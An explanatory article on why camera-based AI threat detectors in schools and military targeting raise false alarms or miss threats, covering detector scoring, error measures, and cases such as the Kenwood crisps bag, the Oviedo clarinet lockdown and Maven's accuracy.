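# False threat detections by vision systems: how clothing and viewing angle mislead them

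## How does a camera system decide that someone is a threat?

Automated threat detection uses computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with images, to search camera footage for weapons, armed people or military equipment. Schools, hospitals and transit agencies run such software on security cameras they already own, and armed forces run it on drone video and satellite pictures. They usually do so because there are too many images for people to review. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of its images.

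The software can raise an alert when there is no threat (a false positive) or miss a real threat (a false negative). Either can happen because a person is wearing something unusual, or because the camera captures an object from an angle that was rare in the model's training images. A false positive can send armed police to a child at school or, in a war, put a civilian's car on a list of targets.

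### From one frame to an alert

*Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (Mandal, Patra and Mahant, 2026) describes a small system of this kind, a university project from Bhilai, India. Its camera delivers 30 frames a second. Software first shrinks each frame to a fixed size, often 640 by 640 pixels for detectors of this family. The image loses detail in this step, so a pistol 60 pixels across in a frame 1,920 pixels wide ends up 20 pixels across.

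The shrunken frame goes to the detector, a model that draws rectangles, called bounding boxes, around parts of the image and gives each one a label such as "gun" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. One object often produces several overlapping boxes, so a clean-up step keeps the highest-scoring box and drops the others. The system then raises an alert if the remaining box scores above a set threshold. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.7 for weapons, so a "weapon" box that scores 0.84 triggers an alert but one that scores 0.62 does not.

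Many systems also wait for the detection to persist over several frames, because detectors occasionally give a high score to something harmless for a single frame. Dumitru and Spînu tested this check on fire and smoke rather than weapons. It cut their fire detector's false alarms from 13 of 25 harmless clips to one, and the detector still caught 23 of 24 real fires. The check filters out brief errors, but a bag mistaken for a weapon can still pass it if someone holds the bag the same way for three seconds, because it looks much the same in all ninety frames.

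Commercial products add further steps. Omnilert, a Virginia company, says that more than 600 American schools use its software. According to Omnilert's *What Is Visual Gun Detection?*, the program first finds a person, then looks for a firearm close to them, then tracks the object across frames to check that the person is holding and moving it like a gun.

According to Matthews (2026) in *What is Omnilalert?*, Omnilert's monitoring staff then review whatever passes the threshold and forward some of it to the school. In Maryland, Baltimore County Public Schools' own safety staff then validate or cancel the alert and notify police only if they validate it, according to the district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* describes a similar chain, with a remote operations centre in the middle, that supposedly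 takes less than five seconds from image to dispatch, which would leave the reviewer a few seconds at most.

Most detections never reach the police. The Baltimore Banner reported that the Baltimore County district counted more than 7,000 cameras, while the state's inspector general for education counted 9,500. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring stage filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the district needed the police. Together, those shares amount to more than 2,500 initial flags for every police notification. Matthews rightly adds that alerts that didn't need the police were not always mistakes, since some involved replica weapons or objects worth a second look.

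Aerial target recognition follows the same steps with images taken from above. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, the American military platform that helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. According to CSIS, computer-vision models label possible targets in live drone and satellite feeds and mark each one with a yellow box, and a person validates the label. A user can compare the available aircraft or missiles and order the strike from the same screen.

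The detector often has little detail to work with. In a satellite image where each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide fills 15 pixels by 6. A person seen from directly above is about two pixels across. Drones fly lower and capture more detail, but they often look down steeply, so the camera records roofs, shoulders and the tops of heads. Infrared images show heat as brightness and don't record colour, so a running engine looks bright and the colour of a jacket is lost. Radar images are made from reflected radio waves, which bounce strongly off metal corners. A detector trained only on colour photographs is of little use on radar images.

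### What the detector learns from labelled images

A detector learns to recognize guns from labeled examples rather than a written description. People draw boxes around guns in thousands of images and label each box. During training, the model proposes its own boxes for an image, and a formula called the loss measures how far these are from the human ones. An algorithm then adjusts each of the model's millions of internal numbers slightly to lower the loss. This process repeats many times over the whole collection of images.

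Dumitru and Spînu took a model that already recognised everyday objects and trained it on 10,041 images for up to 100 passes. Their full collection held 14,336 images, with 12,592 boxes around guns, knives and blunt weapons, all labelled "weapon". It also included pictures of four other kinds of object (smartphones, wallets, banknotes and bank cards, but not umbrellas), which they deliberately left without boxes. Any "weapon" box the model drew on one of these pictures raised the loss, so training pushed it away from calling a phone a weapon.

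Through training, the system learns to respond to visual patterns that appeared with the "gun" label, which might include a dark L-shape, the straight edge of a barrel, or fingers closed around something. These patterns don't have to be part of the gun. If most of the guns in the training images were held by men in dark jackets, responding to dark jackets would also lower the training loss.

The system's decisions therefore depend heavily on its training distribution, the mix of people, objects, angles, places and conditions in the training images. Mandal and colleagues found that public weapon collections consist mainly of guns and knives in scenes outside India, whereas violent incidents in India often involve iron rods and sticks. They filmed 15 scenes with a phone, picked out 336 frames and added them to 7,623 public images. On a combined measure of precision and recall where 1 is perfect,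 their detector scored 0.919 for guns and 0.754 for blunt objects. The scarcity of examples probably explains part of that gap, but rods and sticks also vary more in appearance than pistols do, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of images a system is trained on and the mix it processes in use. A detector trained only on the public images would have this problem at an Indian railway station. Omnilert similarly argues that systems should be trained on real security footage because computer-generated frames lack the noise, blur and uneven light of an actual camera. The argument is plausible, but it favours the company's own method, and the company publishes no figures with it.

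### From raw scores to a percentage

Inside the model, each label first receives a raw score, which can be any number, positive or negative. A common way to turn raw scores into percentages is the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here zᵢ is the raw score for label i, and exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. Suppose a model with three labels scores an object 4 for gun, 2 for phone and 1 for bag. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so gun's share is 54.6 divided by 64.7, or about 84%.

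| Label | Raw score | exp(score) | Softmax | Scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gun | 4 | 54.6 | 84.4% | 98.2% |
| phone | 2 | 7.4 | 11.4% | 88.1% |
| bag | 1 | 2.7 | 4.2% | 73.1% |

The softmax column has to sum to 100%, so if the object is an umbrella, the model still divides the full 100% among gun, phone and bag, the only classes available. Softmax also discards how strong the evidence was overall. Subtracting 5 from every raw score leaves −1, −3 and −4, and "gun" still comes out at 84%, although the lower scores indicate only faint evidence for any of the three.

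Designers can partly fix this by adding a label for "none of these", such as the background class in some detectors. Dumitru and Spînu's action-recognition model applies softmax to three classes, normal, fight and vandalism, and uses "normal" as the catch-all. This works to the extent that the training clips cover the range of normal behaviour.

Many detectors, including recent versions of the widely used YOLO family, instead score each class separately with the formula 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The last column of the table shows the result. These percentages need not sum to 100%, so every label can score low at once. Raw scores of −1, −3 and −4 become 27%, 5% and 2%, all far below a threshold of 0.7, so the umbrella can go unreported. But a high score for another label no longer lowers the percentage for "gun". An object with a raw gun score of 4 gets 98%, even if it also strongly resembles a phone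 or is an umbrella that happens to trigger the gun patterns. Neither method guarantees calibration, which means that the percentage matches how often the model is right.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a school system checks 1,000 video clips, of which 10 show a real gun threat. The software raises 12 alerts, and 8 of them are correct. The other 4 alerts are false positives, and the 2 threats it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 8 out of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of real threats that the system detects, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolkit for analysing detector errors, defines both the same way for individual boxes.

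The base rate is the share of real threats among everything the system looks at, which is 1% in this example. Precision depends heavily on it. If the same software looks at 100,000 clips containing the same 10 threats, and errs on harmless clips at the same rate as before, it produces about 404 false positives alongside its 8 correct alerts. Recall is still 80%, but precision falls to 2%.

Dumitru and Spînu's weapon detector reached a precision of 94.3% and a recall of 90.2% on 2,191 test images, but weapons appeared in 1,747 of those images. That is a base rate of about 80%, far higher than in any school corridor. The test images also came from the same two collections as the training set.

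A stricter filter usually raises precision but lowers recall. When the same researchers filtered fire and smoke detections in still images by confidence, size and colour, the share of harmless images that triggered false alarms fell from 19.4% to 8.9%, but the share of real fire and smoke images detected also fell, from 89.7% to 53.6%.

### Three different mistakes

A count of false positives combines mistakes that have different causes. One such mistake is reporting an object where there is none, such as a gun on a bare wall. To find these cases, Bolya and colleagues compare each of the detector's boxes with the boxes people drew. They score each pair by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. Two equal squares that overlap by half share a third of their combined area, so they score 0.33. If a detector's box scores below 0.1 against every box people drew, the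 researchers' toolkit records a background error. They also describe such a box as "hallucinated". These errors used to be common in good detectors. *You Only Look Once* (2015), which introduced YOLO, reported that 13.6% of the top detections from Fast R-CNN, a leading rival, contained no object. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) still uses this sorting scheme with the same cut-offs.

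A detector can also find a real object and give it the wrong label, for example by drawing a box around a phone and calling it a gun. The toolkit records a classification error if the box overlaps well with a labelled object of another class. In a collection like the one Dumitru and Spînu built, phones are not labelled, so the toolkit would count a "weapon" box around a phone as a background error. A published rate of background errors can therefore include many real objects that the detector mislabelled, and the only way to find out is to look at the pictures.

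The remaining mistake is to label a scene as threatening because of posture or dress. When a man in a camouflage jacket reaches for his hip, the system may correctly detect him and even identify the object in his hand, yet wrongly conclude that he is a threat. Mandal and colleagues built a stage that judges threats after a detection. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, examines a few seconds of video and writes a report, and the system then ranks the threat as critical, high, medium or low. They tested the detector but published no accuracy figures for the ranking. Box-matching tools would not help here because the human labels in these collections identify objects but not people's intentions.

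"Threat" is a judgement about intent. A police officer guarding a school may wear a holstered pistol and pose no threat to it, while an attacker may keep his pistol under his coat, where no camera can see it. Cameras record shape, position and movement, so a detection system has to use visible signs in place of intent: a gun-like object, close to a body, at the angle people hold guns. In Baltimore County, an alert sent armed police to a student with a bag of crisps, and the state's inspector general found that the movement, position and angle of his hand had triggered it.

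In *AI Gun Detection Technology*, Omnilert says its software determines whether a gun "is brandished and is a threat". Its account in *Verification & Escalation* is easier to defend. There, the company concedes that computers have blind spots, "especially when deciphering human behavior and intent", and gives this as the reason for keeping a person in the process.

Military systems face a harder version of the problem, because whether someone is a combatant depends on whether they belong to an armed force or are taking part in the fighting, and often neither is visible from the air. In Biometric Update's *In a military context, bias in AI reflects the decisions*, Ingvild Bode, a researcher on war at the University of Southern Denmark, warns that systems could end up using age, gender or skin tone as a stand-in for combatant status and wrongly assess people as combatants.

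## What errors have been documented in schools and public places?

The errors on public record come mostly from American schools, although hospitals, businesses and the transit agency that serves Las Vegas also run gun-detection software on their cameras. A false alarm at a school tends to result in a police report and a letter to parents, and sometimes a lawsuit. Elsewhere, a guard can check the alarm, find that the object is an umbrella, and not report the error. Walk-through magnetic scanners and systems that detect objects through Wi-Fi signals also make mistakes, but they are not covered here because they don't use camera images.

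### Kenwood High School

The most fully documented case is that of the student with the bag of crisps in Baltimore County. On the evening of 20 October 2025, four teenagers were waiting outside Kenwood High School for a lift home from football practice, eating Doritos that their coach had handed out. At 7:04 p.m. the district's Omnilert software flagged one of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, as possibly holding a gun. According to a lawsuit the teenagers later filed, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring staff then looked at the alert and forwarded it. The alert went to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the county police department.

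The district's reviewers quickly recognized the alert as false. By 7:06 the executive director of school safety, a safety manager and a school-safety official from the county police had looked at the images and cancelled it, according to Baltimore County Public Schools. Under the district's procedure, that should have ended the matter. Other administrators also receive alerts and cancellations, but only for their information.

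Kenwood's principal was one of those other recipients. She opened the alert from a text message on her phone, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The state's inspector general for education later found that zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the text announcing a cancellation. The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach the safety staff and hearing from the police that they had cleared the grounds.

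By then she had already reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. She did so at 7:17, eleven minutes after the cancellation. Because it was after hours, that officer phoned the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". Nobody told the patrol officers that the software had flagged only a possible gun, or that three people had looked at the image and seen none.

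Simpson (2026) describes the police response in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, based on the students' complaint. At least six police cars arrived, and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them, and searched them and their backpacks, but found no weapon. One officer said, "It's the Omnilert." Another thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

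The inspector general mainly criticised procedure. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* summarises the problem as the district losing control of an alert once the police are involved. Safety staff could cancel the alert inside Omnilert, but that did not stop a phone call between two police officers. The inspector general also couldn't confirm the district's claim that it had trained principals in person before switching the system on, because nobody produced attendance logs. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and holding training twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators that November.

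On 17 November 2026 the four students sued. The defendants are the company, the county, its board of education and individual school and police officials, according to *Omnilert*, a page about the case from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students. The students allege unreasonable searches, false imprisonment and negligence. They want damages and a court order barring the county from using Omnilert or anything comparable until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts and passing on cancellations.

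*Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026) blames "both technological and human errors" and says school officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts. Accounts differ on whether the principal knew the alert had been canceled. Lon Engel, one of the students' lawyers, told Focal News that the principal overrode the cancellation, which would mean she knew about it (*Students Sue Baltimore County Schools, Police, and AI Vendor*, 2026). According to the inspector general's account, she missed it. The difference matters for liability and for the remedy, since a clearer cancellation message would help only someone who hadn't noticed the first one.

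Omnilert has said it is "truly sorry for the fear" the students and their families experienced. It has also maintained that the system operated as designed, by detecting a possible threat and forwarding it for human review. That fairly describes the first two minutes, but Omnilert's monitoring staff are part of the service it sells, and they could have stopped the alert before anyone in Baltimore County saw it.

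### The bag or the hand?

The company and the inspector general gave different explanations for the Kenwood alert. A company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the lighting on the Doritos bag, along with other problems in the image, made the bag look like a gun. The inspector general concluded that the software had responded to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, and that it "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag as a threat." Investigators described an unidentified item at about hip or pocket height, tilted a little and sticking out slightly beyond his fingers.

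Allen's description is closer to the second. Police showed him the flagged image, and he told the television station WBAL that "it was two hands and one finger out", as quoted in BABL AI's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Student's Bag of Chips for Weapon*.

The two explanations are probably more compatible than they sound. According to Matthews, the inspector general also listed the object's reflective properties among the causes. A detector computes its score from all the pixels in and around the box, so a shiny edge, an extended finger and a hand at hip height can each raise the score, even if none is enough alone. To separate their effects, someone would have to rerun the software on the same frame, changing one feature at a time by removing the reflection, folding in the finger or raising the hand, and see which change brought the score below the threshold. No such test was reported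 with either explanation.

Other schools would benefit from knowing whether the reflection or the position of the hand mainly caused the alert. If it was the reflection, the district could improve the lighting or Omnilert could train its model on more pictures of shiny packaging. If it was the hand, a phone or a set of keys held the same way might also trigger an alert, and students often hold phones at hip height. The hand is a plausible cause because Omnilert says its software checks whether a person is holding and moving an object as they would a gun.

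The Kenwood error involved angle, but the inspector general's published findings describe only the angle of the hand and the object, not that of the camera. A single image can't fully separate the two, because a bag tilted towards the lens can have much the same outline as a level bag filmed from higher up. No account says the student's clothing contributed to the alert.

Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, suspects that race played a part. The inspector general found that the software "did not show any bias", noting that it does not consider race or gender and focuses on a moving object. That conclusion may be right, but the reason doesn't establish it, because a model that isn't given a person's race can still make more mistakes with dark-skinned people. For instance, the edge of a dark object may be harder to make out against a dark hand. Checking for bias would require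 comparing the number of false alerts for each group of students with how often that group passes the cameras.

A second company, ZeroEyes, made a similar argument to Undark, saying there is "no risk of bias based on skin color" because its platform does no facial recognition. That argument has the same gap. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police if the boys had been white, which nobody could determine by testing the software.

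### The clarinet in Oviedo

A case in Florida seven weeks later did involve clothing. On 9 December 2025 ZeroEyes sent police an alert from Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo. It described a man in camouflage with a suspected weapon pointed down the hallway, held "in the position of a shouldered rifle". The school went into lockdown. According to the police report, cited in the Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025), an officer searched classrooms and found nobody suspicious. Dispatchers then told him that, on a closer look, the rifle might be a band instrument. In the band room, where students were hiding, he found a boy in a military costume with a clarinet.

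The boy had dressed as a military character from the film *Red One* for a Christmas-themed dress-up day. According to the police report, which WKMG News 6 obtained for *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County*, he was wearing a tactical vest as well as camouflage. He told the officer he hadn't realised that he was holding the clarinet in a way that could set off an alert. In a letter to families, the principal still asked parents to talk to their children "about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon". The letter didn't mention the costume, and one parent complained that this had made the system look more foolish than it was.

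Trained reviewers had checked this alert before it went out. ZeroEyes hires reviewers with military or police experience, and its co-founder Sam Alaimo describes them as "very good at identifying guns". They don't watch live video, and the company told Undark that their screens stay blank until the software identifies a gun. A reviewer therefore has little chance to notice beforehand that it is a dress-up day or that a boy has just left band practice.

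Alaimo told the Post, "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school," and said it was better to send police than not to. He said the boy seemed to be aiming the clarinet at a door and looked very much like a gunman about to attack. He also said that school officials and police chiefs want the alert "if you have a fraction of a doubt". The superintendent likewise told a parent that the system had worked as intended.

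Alaimo's defence of a decision made under uncertainty has some force. If a reviewer holds back an alert about a real rifle, people may die, while forwarding one about a clarinet causes a frightening half-hour. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how many harmless objects are flagged for each real rifle, and on what happens when armed officers arrive expecting a gunman. Even if the school is content with the policy, the alert was still a false positive, because both the software and the reviewer took a clarinet for a probable rifle.

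Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union, who has studied school security systems, doubted that the human check adds much in such conditions. He said that someone who is told that a computer has found a gun, and that seconds may be critical, will "err on the side of saying it's a weapon". Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warned that repeated false reports lead to "alarm fatigue", and that armed police looking for a gunman are themselves a danger in a school. David Riedman, who founded a database of school shootings, called these "unproven technologies" marketed as providing certainty. He had worked briefly for ZeroEyes in 2023 before his employment was terminated.

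According to the Post, dispatchers in Oviedo recognised the likely instrument by looking more closely at the image that ZeroEyes had flagged. If so, the image already held enough detail to prevent the lockdown, which is awkward for the company, and the reviewer had too little time or was too certain. WKMG News 6 attributes the correction to a further review of the school's security cameras, which could mean other footage from a better angle.

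How much the costume contributed is uncertain. The alert sent to police mentioned camouflage, and the soldier's outfit probably made a rifle seem more likely to whoever checked the image. It is less clear whether the outfit also raised the detector's score. The pose alone might have been enough, because a long dark tube held at the shoulder resembles a rifle whatever the person is wearing. Testing the detector on the same boy holding the same clarinet in the same way, but dressed in jeans, would settle the question.

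### The gun that raised no alert

The most serious failure on record is a false negative. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, went from a restroom to the nearby cafeteria and fired ten shots in 17 seconds. He killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and then himself. The school's cameras were connected to Omnilert, which raised no alert before the shooting.

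Omnilert has given two explanations. According to Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026), the company said the gunman was too far from the cameras for the software to judge what he was holding. In a statement to Undark, a company vice-president wrote that cameras were present but the gun "was not brandished within the field of view of cameras running visual gun detection". Omnilert has since advised school districts to switch detection on for every eligible camera where they can, which suggests that some of Antioch's cameras were recording without the software analysing the footage.

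Cost is one reason a school might use weapon-detection software on only some of its cameras. In *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025), the Maryland Center for School Safety, a state agency, found that school systems usually license the software this way, at $100 to $300 per camera per year.

These explanations point to different weaknesses. A distant pistol may cover only a few pixels, and a sharper camera or a better model might detect it. If the pistol never came into view of a camera running the software, a better model would not have helped. That would still be a false negative for the school, but a test that measures recall on a set of images would not count it, because there is no image of the gun to include. In its explanations, the company cited neither the gunman's clothing nor an unusual view of the weapon.

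Earlier detection might not have helped much either. If the shooter drew the pistol only as he began to fire, the attack ended within 17 seconds of the gun being drawn. Even if an alert had reached the police in five seconds, as vendors promise, they would have had only 12 seconds to arrive. At Kenwood, the first officer arrived about six minutes after the principal's report.

Antonyous Henin, a student who survived the shooting, sued Omnilert and the installer, System Integrations, on 1 May 2026. His claims against Omnilert include defective design, misrepresentation and failure to warn. Timothy Pastore, the lawyer who wrote the *Legal Brief* column, thinks the failure-to-warn claim may matter most, because Omnilert could be liable even if its software worked exactly as designed. The question would be whether the company told the school clearly enough that detection depends on camera placement,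 lighting, distance and whether the gun is visible. Henin accuses the installer of negligence in configuring and positioning the cameras.

Omnilert had advertised a system of "unparalleled reliability" that could detect guns "before a shot is fired". After the shooting, it reportedly removed the references to reliability from its website and added a notice that false alerts are possible. Henin's lawyers treat the change as an admission, but they may not be able to use it as evidence. American courts generally don't allow later safety improvements as proof of liability, so that companies aren't discouraged from making them. As of November 2026, no court had found the claims to be true.

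### How common are these errors?

The records of other cases are brief. On 7 November 2025, less than three weeks after Kenwood, an Omnilert alert sent police to Parkville High School in the same county. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1267*, an entry based on a single local news report, records that staff kept students in a supervised area while officers searched the school and found no weapon. Either the district's safety staff validated this alert or someone bypassed them again. The Washington Post mentions a 2023 lockdown at a high school in Clute, Texas, after ZeroEyes wrongly reported a person carrying a rifle. Neither account identifies the object that caused the alert or describes what anyone was wearing, so these cases aren't evidence about clothing or angle.

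These few incidents don't show how often false detections happen. They became known because armed police turned up or because the object was absurd, while alerts that a reviewer cancels never make the news. The best figures still come from the Maryland inspector general, who reported 9,500 cameras and thousands of alerts to staff since 2023, fewer than 1% of which needed the police. In their lawsuit, the students interpret this to mean that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives.

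The figures don't support that number. Suppose that 1,000 alerts reached the district and 10 of them led to a police call. If 200 of the other 990 showed replica pistols, the software found something gun-shaped in 21% of the alerts. Whether the replicas count as errors depends on whether the software is meant to detect guns or threats. The 10 police calls might not all have involved a real gun either, since reviewers act on what they believe at the time.

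A false-positive rate in the strict sense is even harder to calculate. It is the share of all harmless scenes that set off an alert, and the inspector general's figures don't include a count of the harmless scenes that passed the cameras. The figures also can't be used to calculate recall, because they don't show how many guns, if any, went unnoticed.

Engel, the students' lawyer, says there are 12 false positives a day across the county. Focal News gives no source for his figure, and he may well be counting every alert that didn't need the police as false. At that rate, each of the 9,500 cameras would average one false alert about every 792 days, or a little over two years, but with so many cameras the district would still deal with false alarms every day. If he is counting only the alerts that reached the district, the software was flagging roughly 300 objects a day before Omnilert's staff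 removed 96% of them.

A ZeroEyes spokesperson told the Post that its product had detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, although the company's statement to Undark described them as "fake and real guns". Neither statement shows what share of alerts were correct, because that would also require the number of false alerts over the same period. Undark found no independent, peer-reviewed study of how well any commercial system of this kind works in schools or elsewhere.

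In 2025 Maryland's legislature ordered a two-year study of weapon detection in schools. All 24 of the state's school systems answered a survey by the Maryland Center for School Safety. Four used AI on camera video and six were considering it. The interim report, published in December 2025, calls alerts for harmless objects "not uncommon" and human verification "essential", but gives no error rates. It also notes that video software can't identify a gun that isn't visible to the camera. The final report, due by 1 December 2026, was to gather formal evaluations of how well the technologies work and whether they are biased.

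## What errors have been documented in military target recognition?

Armed forces disclose much less about their mistakes than schools do. A false alarm at a school can lead to a police report or a letter to parents, but if a detector in a war zone labels a rock as a vehicle, an analyst may dismiss the label without any public record. Most public information about these errors comes from officials' remarks, journalists' interviews with people who built or used the systems, and investigations of strikes that killed civilians.

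### The 2021 Air Force test

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then one of the US Air Force's senior intelligence officials, described a recent test in which an experimental target-recognition program failed at a new viewing angle. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021), the program did well at first at finding a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with an oblique view. When it had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25% of the time, although Simpson said it "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time."

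Those two numbers show very poor calibration. A well-calibrated program that gives 100 answers with 90% confidence gets about 10 wrong, and this one would have gotten about 75 wrong. A stricter threshold might not have helped, because wrong answers with a score of 0.9 would still pass a threshold of 0.8. Simpson's wording doesn't make clear whether 90% was an average confidence score or a figure the developers calculated another way.

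He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, similarly said that programs become "brittle" when too many of their training images come from one angle. These gaps are hard to fill because pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles from many angles are much scarcer than pictures of pedestrians.

The explanation is plausible, since a missile's outline changes with the angle of the camera. But the test can't show how much the angle mattered, because the sensor and the number of missiles also changed, and nobody reported trying the same sensor at both angles. If the new sensor recorded infrared and the old one colour, for example, that alone could have caused much of the drop.

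The Air Force never published the sample size, the model, the test design or what counted as a right answer. The sample size matters because two right answers out of eight would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 65%, while 200 out of 800 would narrow the range to between 22% and 28%.

Later accounts have made the test sound more realistic than it may have been. A March 2026 article in Air Force Times attributes the 25% to "real conditions", but Simpson described a test of an experimental program. His remarks are good evidence that a target-recognition program can be badly wrong yet very confident when the viewpoint and sensor change, but not of how often systems in service make this mistake.

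### How accurate is Maven?

The Pentagon started Maven, the programme behind the targeting platform used in Iran, in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the programme, described its early errors in a Texas Public Radio interview, *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026). The models mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school bus. Their developers had adapted them from commercial models that could recognise wedding cakes and bridal veils. According to Manson, the main consequence was that operators stopped using the software.

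Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives a much more favorable account of the same period, citing a report that the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week into combat trials. But Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, says Maven's detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time, even after operators there had begun to find them useful.

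Both accounts could be true. Suppose a drone's video shows 100 real people and vehicles, and the software finds 80 of them but also marks 100 rocks and trees. Its recall is 80%, yet 100 of its 180 detections, or 56%, are wrong. "Accuracy" could refer to either measure, and neither account defines the term.

The most widely quoted figures come from Pentagon tests that Bloomberg reported in 2024. Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. According to Air Force Times, Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the Bloomberg report, notes that the training data emphasised deserts and that the success rate dropped elsewhere.

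These figures are old, and models have improved a great deal since. CSIS says that "by all accounts" the platform's performance has improved dramatically, but it gives no newer accuracy figure. It does report that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This productivity comparison doesn't give an error rate, because a small team that works that fast could still be passing on wrong labels.

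Manson's 2026 book also reports that models which succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan managed 30% in the Philippines, according to The Economist's review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026). In the Philippines, people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. This is a clear case of distribution shift. The review attributes the drop to the background and doesn't mention any difference in dress, but the result is relevant to clothing because a person's outline depends on the contrast between their clothes and what is behind them.

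The models also performed poorly with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes how the Americans gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight. After training on the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv, the models began to find targets. Retraining evidently helped, but someone first had to notice the problem and then find enough pictures, and a single algorithm might need 10,000 labelled images.

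According to The Economist's review, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, an area 10 kilometres by 10 would contain 1,000 false detections. If the area also contained 50 real military vehicles and Maven found all of them, just under 5% of its detections would be correct. Analysts would have to reject 20 detections for each one they kept, unless other information, such as intercepted radio signals, helped them sort the list.

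A detector with many false positives can still save lives. An analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before an American drone strike. The Maven team later ran its software on the same video, and it detected the man in less than a second. This account comes from people involved in the programme and describes one success, but it is a reminder that analysts also miss people.

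Software that runs on the drone itself has less computing power and no analyst to check its labels. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition on American drones "has not been successful". She blamed the quality of recognition, but also late deliveries, infighting and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of aircraft.

### Soldiers in the same uniform

The Ukrainian company DevDroid makes remotely controlled machine guns that use AI to detect and track people. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, Vadym, a man from the company who gave only his first name, said that AI might fail to tell a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian one because both may be wearing the same uniform. More training images might not prevent this mistake.

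For that reason, DevDroid's guns have no automatic firing option. Vadym said the company could enable one, but first needed more experience and more feedback from ground forces to know when it would be safe. He was describing a risk, and the BBC reports no case of the guns mistaking a Ukrainian for a Russian.

By the usual standards for testing detectors, the software would have made no error in such a case, because it would have correctly labelled a person "person". Allegiance, like intent, may not be visible in the image. If one in ten people who come into view is Ukrainian and the gun fires at everyone it detects, about a tenth of the people it shoots at will be on its own side. Improving the detector's recall would only increase their number. An operator who knows where friendly units are, or can call them on the radio, has information that isn't in the image. The BBC also asks how an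 automated weapon would recognise a soldier who wants to surrender.

Camouflage more often leads to false negatives. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets "because they are all still camouflaged". He didn't explain how the company measured this. He considers the technology better suited to large offensives, in which equipment is out in the open. To protect civilians, his company leaves the final decision to strike to an operator. Every other Ukrainian drone maker that spoke to the paper said it did the same.

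*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes an American test in which eight Marines tried to get past a system trained to recognise Marines. A few turned somersaults, others got under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree. The system detected none of them, which shows that a detector can depend heavily on people looking and moving as they did in its training data. Because the Marines were trying to fool the system, the test doesn't show how often it would miss people who weren't.

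The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage, published in January 2024, of a Russian Lancet-3 drone that locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. The footage alone doesn't show why. The drone may have mistaken the debris for the vehicle. But this kind of lock-on stores an image of a chosen target and follows it, so the drone may instead have lost the vehicle and begun following whatever nearby looked most similar.

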